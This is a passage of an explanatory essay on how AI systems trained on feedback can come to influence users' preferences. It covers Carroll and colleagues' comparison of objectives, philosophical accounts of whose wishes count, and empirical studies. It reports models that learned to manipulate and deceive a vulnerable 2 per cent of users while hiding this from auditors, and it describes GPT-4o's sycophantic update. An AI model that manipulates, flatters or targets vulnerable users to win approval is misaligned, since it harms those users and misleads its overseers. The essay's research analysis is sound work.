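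Here the longer horizon is better for the reader, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also make other strategies worthwhile, such as building a habit over weeks. Carroll and colleagues also construct a problem in which influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence scores higher only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive to influence.

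It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube predicted how much each candidate video would add to the viewer's watching time over the whole session, and picked the one with the highest prediction. Developers then retrain the predictions on the sessions that these choices produced, and the program again picks the video with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop is a form of *policy improvement*, the basic procedure of reinforcement learning. With accurate predictions, it therefore converges on the policy that maximises watching time over the session, even though each decision looks short-sighted. Real recommenders have noisier predictions and changing audiences, and nobody has measured how much that weakens the effect.

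### Eight objectives

A developer could instead choose an objective that accounts for preference changes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. In the table, R_θ(t) is the reward for step t as scored by a person with parameters θ, θ_t are the person's actual parameters at that step, H is the number of steps, and sums run over all steps. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected value of the corresponding formula.

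| Objective | Formula | Motive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R_θ_t(t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob |
| Final | Σ R_θ_H(t) | People judge better in hindsight | Only the changed person's verdict counts |
| Initial | Σ R_θ₀(t) | The system cannot alter a verdict already given | Locks in early preferences, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | Σ over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ under π₀)·R_θ(t) | People change anyway, so use the preferences they would have had without the system | Still makes Derek a poet, and still serves clickbait |
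| Constrained real-time | Σ R_θ_t(t), allowing only policies that leave the course of θ as it is under π₀ | Rules out influence altogether | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | R_θ_t(t), one step at a time | Influence cannot pay off later if later steps don't count | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ R_θ*(t) for one chosen θ* | Some states of mind are better judges than others | Somebody has to choose θ* |
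| ParetoUD | Value of π ≥ value of π₀ under every θ, with no avoidable loss | Nobody's earlier or later self should be worse off | Often permits only inaction |

The final-reward objective gives the system the most freedom. It favours converting Bob even when there is only one step, because the converted Bob scores the conversion at 100 and natural Bob's score of −100 is not counted.

The last objective, ParetoUD, requires *unambiguous desirability* (UD), which means that every version of the person must rate the policy at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This allows some influence on the person's preferences. In one example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor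 would prefer the career they ended up in, but both of them, and the present Taylor, agree that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

The drawback of this safety is that ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of a person that any policy could bring about, including versions that only manipulation could create. If some sequence of videos would turn Bob into a man who objects to vaccine reminders, then a reminder that natural Bob wants is no longer unambiguously desirable, even if the system never shows him those videos. A developer could exclude such versions, but would then have to decide which changes are illegitimate, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

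Carroll and colleagues argue that each current method comes close to one of these objectives, although nobody chose one when designing the methods. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to the real-time objective, since users click according to their tastes at that moment. IRL comes close to the initial objective if demonstrating a task leaves the demonstrator's preferences unchanged, because the system keeps maximising the reward she had during the demonstration. Learning a reward model once and then using it to train a chatbot on long conversations also comes close to the initial objective.

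Ordinary RLHF can be read in two ways, depending on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, the annotator judges the answer after reading all of it, as in the final objective, and an answer can score higher by flattering her or hiding its weaknesses. If each reply is a step, the objective is myopic. These comparisons depend on several simplifications, including that the system can infer the person's frame of mind from the state. Without these simplifications, the learned reward blends judgements that many people made in many moods, and the developer is using a privileged θ* that no actual person holds.

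### Whose judgement counts

Putting θ into the state gives an ordinary MDP with one reward function, but the developer must still decide whose judgement that function expresses. Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step gives the real-time objective, under which the system converts Bob. An assistance game leaves the same decision open, because the robot must maximise the person's reward but the game doesn't specify which date's preferences define it.

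Developers can't make the decision from the mathematics alone either. Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's example with a digital personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want the trainer to nudge her. After it nudges her, she feels energetic and is glad to be nudged even when tired. The states, transitions and rewards are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but an objective that depends only on these elements must treat the two cases alike. A fuller description might distinguish them, for instance by recording that the videos are false and the benefits of exercise are real. Developers would then need to know in advance which such facts matter, and collect them for every situation the system might encounter.

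Each answer has merits. Serving a person's *present wishes* respects her as she is now and doesn't hold her to wishes she has given up. This is close to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, which holds that it is rational to act on one's current aims without giving special weight to future ones. A system following this approach would replan at each step using the person's current reward function, and would score the whole future by that function. It would then have no reason to make her future wishes easier to satisfy. But it would abandon Alice's diet as soon as she asked for fast food, and it would keep serving Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them.

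*Initial wishes* deserve weight when people make plans specifically to bind themselves, as Alice did. But the initial moment is usually just when a user signed up, and most of what they wanted then was not a commitment. A system could reasonably hold a user to an instruction they marked as lasting without also preserving their original taste in music.

A third answer is to use her *considered wishes*, meaning what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. In philosophy, the ideal observer theory takes this view, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" applies it to AI. This handles mistakes of fact well, since the man who gives up eggs because of outdated advice would not want to if he knew better. But nobody is in that ideal state, so a learner has no comparisons or demonstrations from it. The learner would have to work out which ordinary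 choices were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this cannot be done from behaviour alone.

Finally, a system could make only *changes that every version of the person would accept*. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to a debate about nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing how people judge, and suggested requiring their approval before the nudge as well as after. Bob's conversion and nudging Diana off the couch both pass the first test but fail the second, so the stricter rule would forbid them both.

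Pettigrew has also proposed that people making their own decisions take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want. This avoids giving any self a veto, but a machine using this method would need to know the weights. If it asked Bob for them, the two Bobs would give different answers.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) explains why none of these answers has been generally accepted. Parfit argued that the psychological links within a life, such as memory, intention and character, come in degrees. A person may be only weakly connected to who she will be in forty years, and a conflict between her present and future selves then begins to resemble a conflict between two people. Parfit thought we could not in practice settle it by judging the life as a whole, from no particular date, because we always judge at some time, with the values we have then. A machine doesn't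 have to share the user's place in time, but its developers have to give it some way of weighing preferences held at different times, and they face the same difficulty.

Some critics conclude that preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll and Franklin, argues that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. A good doctor doesn't flatter patients, even those who would come to enjoy it, because flattery breaks the standards of the job. With such standards, we can clearly judge Bob's recommender without deciding which version of Bob is the real one.

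It helps less with Alice, because two reasonable descriptions of an assistant's role could differ on whether a standing instruction outranks a new one. The standards also change as society does, and a system with enough users could influence that change. But they have a practical advantage over individual preferences because many people set them in public, so a chatbot cannot rewrite them during a conversation with one user.

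### What training on feedback has produced

An objective can reward a system for influencing people's preferences even if no real training run produces a system that does so. To show that training changes what people want, a study would need real people, a system trained on their reactions, and a measurement of their preferences outside the system. Each of the following studies lacks at least one of these.

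In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and others trained recommenders, both myopically and with reinforcement learning, on simulated users whose preferences responded to what they saw. They also trained a model to predict from users' histories how a new recommender would change their preferences, so that a developer could check before releasing it. They used two reference points for a safe change: the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if recommendations were random. Recommenders penalized for moving users away from these reference points kept them significantly closer than recommenders without the penalty.

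The model's evaluations of the trained recommenders correlated strongly with the true evaluations and ranked the recommenders in the same order. The researchers could check this because they had written the simulated users' preferences. With real users, they could check only whether the model predicted clicks, and would need an assumption about how clicks reflect preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can work if people respond roughly as the model predicts. Using random recommendations as a reference point also involves judging which changes are natural.

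Language models allow more direct forms of influence, since they can tailor an argument to the person reading it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

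If only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations from a deployed system would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Average approval would also look healthy, because the other 98 per cent of users would be getting good answers. Williams and Carroll warn that two remedies, more safety training and filtering the outputs with another language model, are less promising than they seem.

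The researchers decided how vulnerable users would react in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about how many real people would reward manipulation. It does show that if some do, a model can learn to find them through ordinary training. The models tested are also now old. In newer work on o3 by Højmark and colleagues, later stages of reinforcement learning made the model follow its grader more closely when the grader's wishes conflicted with other people's. That experiment didn't involve influencing anyone, but if users' approval is the grade, a stronger tendency to pursue it would make the problem worse.

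The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

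The usual tests did not catch the sycophancy. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. If a system improves its score by pleasing people, this fault will also improve its results in a trial that measures how pleased they are. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the trial results are good.

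The episode also shows the weakness of short horizons. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users give a thumbs-up within seconds, so it records that they found the reply pleasant but not whether the advice was good.

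This is fairly good evidence that training on approval produces approval-seeking, though OpenAI changed several things at once and presented its explanation as an early assessment. It is not evidence that the model changed what anyone wanted. People may have liked flattery just as much before the update, and the model may have been exploiting a fixed weakness in the ratings, as in over-optimisation. To show that preferences changed, OpenAI would have needed to find that extended use of the model made people want more flattery, or judge flattering answers less critically, than similar people who had not used it.

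### What conversation can do to people

Persuasion studies supply the missing measurement by recording people's views before and after a conversation with a machine. But researchers usually tell the machine to persuade, so the studies can show that influence is possible, and how large it is, without showing that training on feedback would produce it.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their subjects, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching,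 the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

Some of this influence lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o about a British political issue remained a month later. An agent with a one-month horizon could therefore still benefit from its influence on a user after a single conversation ended, while one that counted only the current session could not.

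AI can also do the reverse of what it did to Bob. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and had the AI just give relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than with the original version. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them also made no detectable difference. A version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse.

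This is a change in beliefs, so it would not count as preference drift, but it would count as influence because it would change θ. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A rule against all influence would prohibit both. For example, the constrained real-time objective would forbid the AI from correcting a conspiracy theorist unless he would have changed his mind at the same time without it. The distinction is harder to apply to a long stream of true but one-sided facts, because the reader can check each fact without learning what the AI left out.

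Researchers arranged all these conversations, and people may behave differently when they open a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

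| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the real world, despite the strong results in studies. Both are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could quietly turn many of its users into Bobs on a political question.

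These results are weaker evidence about influence incentives. The covert chatbot could act only when users raised one subject, and it had to move them away from a view they already held. A system trained on approval, with no assigned topic or direction, would shift people in whatever way was easiest and most rewarding. It might increase their taste for reassurance or their habit of asking the chatbot first, which may be easier to change than an opinion on economic policy. Small effects could also be enough to shape training, because training averages over many conversations and can respond to a difference that no single user would notice.

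However, a slow change in someone's tastes is hard to trace to the reply that started it. Most training on feedback rewards one reply at a time, so it may never find strategies that take eight weeks to work. The experiment by Velez and colleagues could be adapted to test this. Researchers would randomly assign new users to either a chatbot trained on its users' ratings or an otherwise identical one without that training. At the start and several months later, they would ask both groups in a separate survey what they want from a chatbot.
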